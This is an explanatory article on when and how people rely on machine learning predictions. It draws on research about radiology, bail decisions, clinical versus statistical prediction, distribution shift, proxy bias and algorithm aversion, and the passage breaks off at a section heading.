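# Relying on machine learning predictions in human decisions

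## What does it mean to rely on a model's prediction?

People rely on a machine learning prediction when they let a computer model's estimate of something unknown determine or influence their decision. In machine learning, a program learns its rules from past examples instead of having a programmer write them. The prediction may concern the future, such as whether a defendant will return to court, or the present, such as whether a scan shows disease.

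A radiologist examining a chest X-ray might also see a model's prediction on the screen, such as a 70% probability of airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood. Deciding what to do about the patient is separate from judging that probability, because the decision also depends on how bad it would be to miss a disease and how bad it would be to send a healthy person for needless tests. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured the two separately in 227 professional radiologists. For each condition, the radiologists moved a slider to report how probable they thought it was, then answered yes or no to whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. From both answers, the researchers could estimate how heavily radiologists weighed a missed disease against a false alarm.

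### From prediction to decision

The step from probability to action has a simple form. Write p for the probability of disease, c_FP for the cost of acting on a healthy patient (a false positive) and c_FN for the cost of failing to act on a sick one (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when

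p / (1 − p) > c_FP / c_FN,

which amounts to p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). The right-hand side of that last expression is the threshold.

Suppose a missed disease is nine times as bad as a needless follow-up scan. The scan is then justified if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so a prediction of 70% is high enough. Now suppose the decision is whether to perform a dangerous operation, and operating on a healthy patient is four times as bad as leaving a sick one untreated. The threshold is then 80%, so the same prediction is too low to justify operating, even though it could be correct in both cases.

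People have to judge how much each kind of error matters. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests asking a doctor for the largest number of patients they would biopsy to find one cancer. A doctor who answers ten accepts nine needless biopsies per cancer, which puts the threshold for biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer. Another doctor may answer thirty, and data cannot show that either is mistaken.

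Real decisions often have more than two options. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds in the probability of disease for a physician who can also order a test. The physician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between. A prediction can therefore matter by changing how closely people examine a case. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a commercial model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Women with scores of 1 to 9 had one radiologist read their images, and women with a 10 had two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

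### Where the score comes from and how good it is

Agarwal and colleagues used a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels for fourteen common findings. In this kind of training, software runs an image through the model, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers then test the model on images they held back from training. Given a new X-ray, the finished model returns a probability between 0 and 1 for each finding. It uses only the image, not the patient's history or laboratory results.

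A prediction can be scored as correct only by comparing it with a label. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists to assess each of their 324 patients and counted a condition as present when the average of the probabilities the specialists gave exceeded 50%. Accuracy in that study therefore means agreement with the specialists.

A model's score becomes a class, such as "disease" or "no disease", when someone chooses a threshold. That choice involves judging how serious each kind of error is, so a person who sees only the class relies on someone else's judgement, often without knowing what it was.

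Several measures describe how well the classes fit the facts. Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease:

| | Flagged by the model | Cleared by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with the disease | 80 | 20 |
| 900 patients without it | 90 | 810 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the model classifies correctly, here 890 of 1,000, or 89%. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags, here 10%. Accuracy alone can mislead when a disease is rare. A rule that cleared everyone in this example would be 90% accurate but miss every sick patient. Although the false-positive rate looks low, more than half of the 170 flagged patients are healthy.

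Lowering the threshold catches more of the sick but also flags more of the healthy, so sensitivity is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported both for the Swedish trial. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the model's support and 73.8% with the standard two readers, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the gain in sensitivity did not come with more false alarms. The results with the model's support measure how radiologists and the model performed together, not how the model performed alone. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and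 perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients by risk. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns 70%, about 70% turn out to have the disease, and likewise for other values. A model that gave a score of 10% to all 1,000 patients in the example above would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Halving every score of a good model would preserve its ranking but ruin its calibration. A patient whose true risk is 16% would then score 8%, and a doctor who acts only on scores of 10% or more would send that patient home. People's probability estimates can be miscalibrated too. To check whether this explained their results, Agarwal and colleagues converted each radiologist's stated probabilities into the frequencies with which disease was actually present, and the main patterns held.

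A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from text to predict how a passage continues. It can also make predictions about the world when someone describes a case and asks for a diagnosis, or asks whether a claim is true. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied physicians who received suggested diagnoses with explanations that a language model had written. Developers can also train such a model further on a particular task, as in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, where the first round of extra training used 384,208 X-ray images. The model usually answers in prose, and any percentage it gives needs to be checked against outcomes, like any other score.

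### Who decides

A model can decide alone. An organisation fixes the rule in advance, and cases go through without anyone looking at them individually. Medicine has moved some way towards this: the editorial *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which is sceptical of the trend, mentions ChestLink, a chest X-ray system with a sensitivity of 99.9% in screening. (Flagging every X-ray would achieve 100%, so the number needs its false-positive rate before anyone can judge it.)

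Elsewhere a person chooses case by case whether to hand the prediction over. Handing it over, for one case or for a whole class of them, is delegation. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a set of lecture slides, describes the choice as a comparison of expected payoffs. Let P_m be the person's estimate of the chance that the model is right, P_h the estimate of the chance that he or she is right unaided, R the reward for a correct answer and L the loss from a wrong one. Then

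value of relying = P_m × R − (1 − P_m) × L
value of not relying = P_h × R − (1 − P_h) × L.

If being right earns R and being wrong loses L, the expected payoff of relying on the model exceeds that of relying on one's own judgment by (P_m − P_h) × (R + L), where P_m and P_h are the probabilities that the model and the person are right. On this account, the person should rely on the model whenever it seems more likely to be right, however high the stakes. Stakes can affect the choice only if the payoffs differ between the two options, as when a doctor expects more blame for wrongly overruling a machine than for wrongly following it. Both probabilities are the person's own guesses, and Liao attributes too much or too little reliance to errors in those guesses or in the payoffs.

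Most medical systems provide predictions as advice, which a person sees before making the decision. Agarwal and colleagues note that the tools the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for clinical decisions are typically used this way. Courts have also used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as advice, with the judge free to depart from the score. People can rely on advice partially. For example, a radiologist whose own estimate is 40% may move to 50% after seeing a prediction of 70%. Language models allow more forms of partial reliance. Liao points out that a user may adopt an answer whole, edit it, or take only an idea from it, so a doctor might accept a suggested diagnosis but discard the reasoning given for it.

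### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Researchers distinguish relying on a machine from trusting it, although the two mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. They mostly follow Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on pilots, plant operators and others who supervise machines. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation leaves that individual uncertain and vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine, although some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an inanimate object. Reliance is what the person does. Beliefs about the machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

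People can trust a system without relying on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS after a bad experience but still bases sentences on it, either for lack of an alternative or to shift responsibility. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described something similar. They called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning. Self-reports are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but the students' motive is easy to believe.

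*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found only a loose link between trusting a system and following it. Participants judged claims with the help of the system's verdicts, and those who trusted it more also followed it more. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust account for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the differences in following. Participants with less trust made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who checks in this way may well end up agreeing with the verdict, which is one reason low trust need not mean low agreement.

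Researchers who want to know about both trust and reliance have to measure each separately. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had physicians rate the quality of advice on chest X-rays and also make the diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but radiologists rated it lower when it was labeled as coming from AI. Those ratings show the radiologists' attitude toward the advice, not how they used it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn against using a trust questionnaire to measure reliance, though they also find that researchers have yet to agree on how to measure whether reliance is appropriate. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities, not the match between probabilities and frequencies.

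### Measuring how far advice moves people

Delegation is easy to observe because either the model or the person produced the answer. Reliance on advice is harder to observe, because a radiologist who reports 70% after seeing a prediction of 70% may have settled on that number before seeing it. Records of real chatbot conversations have a related gap. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that they preserve the user's next message but seldom the belief behind it or the decision that follows.

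To measure how much people rely on advice, psychologists ask for their opinion before giving them the advice. In the judge-advisor experiment, the "judge" (the person who has to decide) makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes a version with 30 students and 15 questions about the dates of historical events. For example, a student who first answered that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 might learn that another person had said 1830, and could then keep or change the answer. The advice came from earlier respondents' answers, and the students earned a bonus for accurate final answers, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

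The weight of advice expresses the result as a single number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the first estimate is 100, the advice 140 and the final estimate 120, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5, because the person moved half the distance toward the advice. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The student who moves from 1905 to 1875 after hearing 1830 has a weight of 30/75, or 0.4, and the radiologist who goes from 40% to 50% after seeing 70% has a weight of one third.

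Yaniv's students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had a personal average below 0.5. Since the advice came from people much like themselves, they had little reason to favour their own answers so strongly. Yaniv argues that they did so because people can inspect the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons behind someone else's. Researchers can use the same procedure with a model as the adviser, and the weight of advice then measures how much people rely on its predictions. For yes-or-no answers, researchers can instead count how often people switch to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it.

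Asking for a first estimate has the drawback that the person looks at the case twice, and the second look alone may change the answer. Agarwal and colleagues ran one version of their experiment in this order. In another, radiologists read the same patients' cases with and without the model's probabilities in sessions at least two weeks apart, so that their memory of the earlier reading would fade. With all versions combined, showing the probabilities narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the model's by 18.3%.

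The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It is also hard to interpret when the final estimate lies outside the range between the first estimate and the advice, which happened in fewer than 5% of Yaniv's cases. Averaging the weights can hide differences in how people use advice. An average weight of 0.3 could come from ten people who each move three-tenths of the way to the advice, or from three who adopt it outright and seven who ignore it. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a choice between ignoring the advice, adopting it and compromising between it and the first estimate.

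## When do models predict better than people, and when does the advantage fail?

Whether someone should follow a model depends first on whether the person or the model is more likely to be right. Researchers have compared people with formulas since the 1920s. The early formulas were simple enough to work out by hand, and they usually did at least as well as the experts.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest comparison they knew of, which concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended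 again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at picking out men who would succeed on parole, but much worse at picking out those who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for every man.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such comparisons in the book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person thinks over the evidence and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the evidence. The difference lies in how the facts are put together, not in what kind of facts they are, so a formula may include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient as one of its inputs. Meehl found about 20 studies, and in all of them the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. (Meehl scored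 one study for the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.)

One study compared college counsellors with a formula that predicted students' first-year grades from an aptitude test and their school record. The counsellors had the same information, plus several more test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

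*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest meta-analysis of studies comparing predictions by formulas and by clinicians. It pools the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, from medical diagnosis to parole violation. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl report that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were close to a tie and 8 favoured the clinicians. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference in accuracy was at least about as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

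In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians, which makes the result harder to dismiss. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which clinicians reliably predicted better than the formula, but the eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common.

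These results apply to problems with a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, which Recht points out are the only kind Meehl considered. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what might be troubling a patient.

### Why crude formulas win

A formula can predict better than experts even if its weights are not fitted to data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares an admissions committee's ratings of psychology graduate students with faculty ratings of the same students some years later. The two correlated at 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula with statistically fitted weights for test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 with the later ratings. Weighting the three equally, after putting them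 on a common scale, gave a correlation of 0.48.

The committee's figure is shaky. It rests on 23 students, all of whom the committee had already chosen to admit, and leaving out the applicants it rated lowest tends to reduce the correlation. But Dawes found the same pattern elsewhere, including in tasks where the judges had played no part in selecting the cases:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
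|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades of the same students (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The second column of figures comes from formulas fitted to the judges' own answers. Such a formula uses only the judge's own way of weighing the facts, yet on average it predicted better than the judge because it gives the same answer to the same facts every time. Suppose a judge's usual way of weighing the facts would correlate at 0.50 with the outcome, but mood, tiredness and other chance factors add random variation to the judge's answers as large as the variation that comes from the facts. The correlation then falls to 0.50/√2, or about 0.35.

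Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only the direction of each fact (better grades always counted in a student's favour). On average, even these formulas predicted better than the judges. When every fact counts in the right direction, changing the weights has rather little effect on how the cases rank. For example, if X and Y are unrelated facts on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Adding facts together also improves the prediction. If X and Y each correlate with an outcome at 0.30, their sum correlates with it at 0.42.

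People still have to choose the facts and decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thinks they do this well but are bad at combining the facts. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, recorded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' recorded observations did.

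Fitted weights improve predictions when there are enough past cases, which Dawes puts at 15 to 20 for each fact in the formula. A modern model trained on hundreds of thousands of cases can also find patterns that a simple sum would miss. If it returns the same score for the same input, it is also as consistent as the old formulas.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described how a person could predict better than a formula. Suppose a table of past behaviour gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will put the probability near zero, while the table still gives 90% because it has no entry for broken legs.

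The broken leg example is an extreme case of contextual information, facts that the person has and the model lacks. A radiologist has such information when she knows a patient's history and the model sees only the image. The difficulty is telling whether a fact is a good reason to overrule the model. If the table predicts a visit on 100 Fridays and is right on 90 of them, a friend who overrules it on five, and is right on four, raises the total to 93. A friend who sees special circumstances on 20 Fridays, overrules the table each time, and is right on six lowers the total to 82. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if the person is right more than half the times they overrule it.

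Meehl therefore wanted to track the exceptions too, by checking how often a clinician has been right when calling a patient an exception. The 136 studies suggest that people see too many exceptions, since the clinicians usually had extra information but seldom predicted better because of it.

Recht calls this a rigged game because the scoring method favours the formula from the start. Suppose 100 people have identical records and 30 of them go on to reoffend. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Giving all 100 a probability of 30% scores 0.21, and no other single probability scores lower. A person can do better only by using information outside the record to tell some of the 100 apart. Once people agree to judge predictions by their average score, they can find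 the best prediction from the recorded data by counting outcomes among people with the same record.

Recht's argument is right about the best possible rule, but the studies are still informative because the clinicians could have predicted better than the formulas. The formulas were far from the best possible, some had arbitrary weights, and the clinicians were free to use facts outside the record.

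In 1942, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to judging individuals by group averages. He argued that if 80% of a group of delinquents reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, since each person's future depends on his or her own life. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and a revolver with five. The prisoner will either live or die, but would be foolish to ignore the odds. They grant that choosing which group to use is a real problem, because the same patient belongs to many groups, each with its own rate.

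### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues ran a much larger test on bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. The researchers used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on part of the data to predict failure to appear from facts available to the judge, such as the current charge and past convictions, and tested it on the rest.

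Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of these released defendants failed to appear in court.

Going further is difficult because of the selective labels problem: we can observe whether defendants return to court only if a judge released them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates how likely defendants are to fail to appear among those a judge thought safe enough to release, not among all defendants.

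Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge can see that 50 of them have family in the courtroom. The judge releases those 50, and 10% fail to appear. The judge jails the other 50, 40% of whom would have failed to appear if released. The true rate for the whole group is therefore 25%, but the recorded rate is 10% because the data cover only the defendants who were released. A model trained on these data would recommend releasing all 100, and checking it against the recorded outcomes would not reveal the mistake.

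No one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so the judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, whose outcomes they knew, and asked whom a stricter judge should jail next. Stricter judges jailed an additional 13 percentage points of defendants and cut failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing people in the order of the model's scores would have achieved the same cut with an additional 6.3 points. This comparison only adds people to jail, so it doesn't require guessing the unobserved outcomes.

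The best-known estimates come from Kleinberg and colleagues, who assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption fails in the courtroom example. In the version published in 2018, they estimated that if the model made every decision, failures to appear could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. They also found that the change could reduce racial disparities in jailing. They still found gains under much more pessimistic assumptions, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. But the result comes from a simulation, and judges who receive a score may not follow it.

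The study also found evidence against the idea that judges gain an advantage by seeing "broken legs", the unusual facts that a model misses. It trained a second model to predict what judges would decide, then used those predictions in place of the judges' decisions. The model did far better than the judges it imitated, as Dawes's imitations had. Judges' departures from their own usual practice therefore made their decisions worse overall.

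Statisticians are still working out how much anyone can conclude from such data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible results, instead of a single figure, for cases where the judge sees things that the records omit. A single figure requires assuming that release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record, and that people with every kind of record have some chance of release. The law can make the second assumption false. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

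The problem extends well beyond courts to any setting where earlier decisions screened people in or out (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, treats the problem as the central obstacle to comparing AI with human decisions, since the only data available come from the system that the AI is supposed to improve.

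### Hurricanes and world events

Weather forecasts avoid this obstacle, because a prediction doesn't change where a storm goes. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the first in which the US National Hurricane Center used Google DeepMind's model, the model predicted the paths of storms more accurately than the center's official forecasts. Like the counsellors who predicted students' grades, the center's forecasters did worse than the model even though they had their own knowledge and could consult the model before issuing their forecasts. However, one season is a small sample.

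Political and economic events are harder for models to predict because each is unlike the last, so there is no large set of similar cases to learn from. ForecastBench, an ongoing competition run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks language models and people for the probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records, and 0.101 for the best language model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Models had already overtaken the general public. The institute projected from the trend that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to who is ahead now.

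### A changed population

A model's accuracy on held-back test cases is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new cases from the same population, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. That accuracy is not guaranteed in a different population. A difference between the two populations is called distribution shift, and it can come from a change of place or the passage of time. For example, when the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many of the early symptoms were no longer useful for predicting infection.

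Some models fail in a new place because they relied on cues other than signs of the disease. For example, a model may classify X-rays by the notes that staff wrote in the margins, which works only at hospitals where staff annotate X-rays in the same way. Grote and colleagues call this shortcut learning.

A well-known example of a model performing worse outside its developer's own tests is the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model was meant to warn staff early. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the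 alert threshold the study examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

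A model can also become less useful in a new population without getting any worse at telling the sick from the healthy. Suppose it flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The chance that a flagged patient is sick is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. For 1,000 patients this gives:

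| Prevalence | Sick and flagged | Healthy but flagged | Flagged patients who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 180 of 260, or 69% |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 18 of 116, or 16% |

A specialist clinic might see the first group and a general screening programme the second. A doctor who moves from the clinic to the screening programme and keeps assuming that each alert is probably right will be wrong on five out of six alerts, even though the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate haven't changed.

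Grove and Meehl thought clinicians worried too much about using a formula on a population different from the one it was developed on. If a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several places and loses half of that advantage in a new one, it is still more accurate. A clinician's experience also comes from particular patients and may apply no better elsewhere. But this argument works only if the formula starts with a large advantage, and the Michigan result shows that a developer's own figures are not enough to establish one. Either way, Grove and Meehl's advice to apply the formula and have someone count its hits and misses over a few hundred local cases is sound.

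The counting has to continue because populations keep changing. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their models for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades after they have stopped working well.

### The wrong target

A model can predict accurately and still mislead if it predicts the wrong thing. Developers often have no record of the outcome they care about, so they train the model to predict a proxy, which is something related that they can measure. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives the example of using the cost of a patient's health care as a proxy for how much care the patient needs.

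*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The model ranked patients by predicted cost, as a proxy for need. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the score that led to automatic selection, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, for reasons that include poorer access to care, so accurate predictions of their costs underestimated their needs. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

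The researchers found the problem by comparing the model's scores with the patients' health. Comparing them with actual costs would not have exposed it, because the model predicted costs accurately. Kleinberg and colleagues made the same kind of check on bail, because they worried that a model trained on failure to appear might release people who went on to commit violent crimes. They found that every category of crime fell. The choice of target still mattered, since a model trained directly on violent crime could have cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without jailing more people.

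### Outcomes that are hard to predict

Sometimes neither people nor models predict well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had data on 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

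The best models accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes. A simple formula using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well, which shows that more data and more elaborate methods may add very little. The challenge did not compare the models with people, so it does not show whether a social worker would have done better or worse.

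A dean objected to Dawes that the formula for graduate admissions correlated at only 0.4 with later success, and the committee's judgments at 0.2. "Twice nothing is nothing," the dean wrote. Dawes replied that accounting for 16% of the variation (0.4 squared) is better than accounting for 4%, and that nobody had given a reason to think the other 84% was predictable.

That is a good reply when a university has a fixed number of places and must rank the applicants somehow. It is weaker when a decision requires a high probability. If 6% of families face eviction and the model can barely tell which ones, nearly all well-calibrated scores will be close to 6%. An agency that may step in only when eviction is more likely than not would almost never act on the model. An agency that acted on the highest scores anyway would mostly pick families who were not facing eviction.

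### Predictions that change the outcome

Unlike hurricanes, people respond to forecasts, so a model can change what it predicts. Grote and colleagues call this performativity. For instance, forecasts of an epidemic influence when a government ends a lockdown, which affects how far the disease spreads.

Acting on a correct prediction can make it look wrong. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents 40 of those cases. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so 80 of the 100 alerts will later look false. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it may rate similar patients as low-risk.

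A prediction by a person or a model can also help cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. Dawes describes a waiter who expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them carelessly and receives a small tip. Something similar may have happened with a list of 426 people whom Chicago police had identified by computer as at high risk of gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for one. The paper suggests that officers used the list to look for suspects after shootings. If so, some of the arrests resulted from the list and are not evidence that it was accurate.

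Researchers can separate a prediction's accuracy from its effects by having the model score everyone and randomly withholding some of the scores from the people who would act on them. Outcomes in the withheld cases show how accurate the predictions were, and comparing them with outcomes in the other cases shows what acting on the predictions achieved. But a patient might die because a sepsis alert was withheld, so a hospital that already trusts its model has good reason to refuse the test.

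## When do people choose a model over themselves or another person?

People often rely on their own judgement when a more accurate model is available. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used formulas to make clinical predictions, more than fifty years after Meehl's book. The survey can't establish why the rest did not, since some may have had no suitable formula. Experiments provide better evidence about the reasons because researchers can offer every participant the same model and pay them for accuracy.

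### Seeing the model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five earlier experiments of this kind by the same researchers. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. For each of several real past students, they saw eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's rank among classmates on a measure combining grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model also predicted each student's rank from the same facts.

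The researchers varied what people saw before choosing between the model and themselves. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, another made 15 predictions and saw how they had done, a third saw both records, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. They had to make the same choice for all ten students.

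People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. The model's predictions were off by an average of 22 percentiles, but the participants' were off by 27.

People who have seen only the model's errors have some reason to doubt it, because they can't compare those errors with their own. But people who saw both records also turned away from the model, even though 83% of them, across the five experiments, saw it do better than the human. Those who saw the model do better still chose it less often than people who had never seen it make predictions, although in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

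Two of the experiments used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it. This also happened when the alternative was an earlier participant's predictions, so attachment to one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

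Dietvorst and colleagues called it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human's judgement to a model's even though the model is at least as accurate. They think it arises because people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human's results, which were worse, clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

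Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. In the larger airline experiment, with 1,036 participants, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. In fact, the model got 6 right and people got 2. Participants who had seen the model's results and their own lowered their estimates to 16 for the model and 9 for themselves. They still expected the model to do better than they would, but they were less willing to bet on it than those who had seen no results.

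That effect was modest in this experiment. Among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55% bet on it after seeing it perform, compared with 63% of those who had not. Participants also said that the model weighed information more consistently but that people were better at learning from mistakes. They may have expected the model to keep making errors after they saw it make one, but thought they could correct their own.

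### A little control over the prediction

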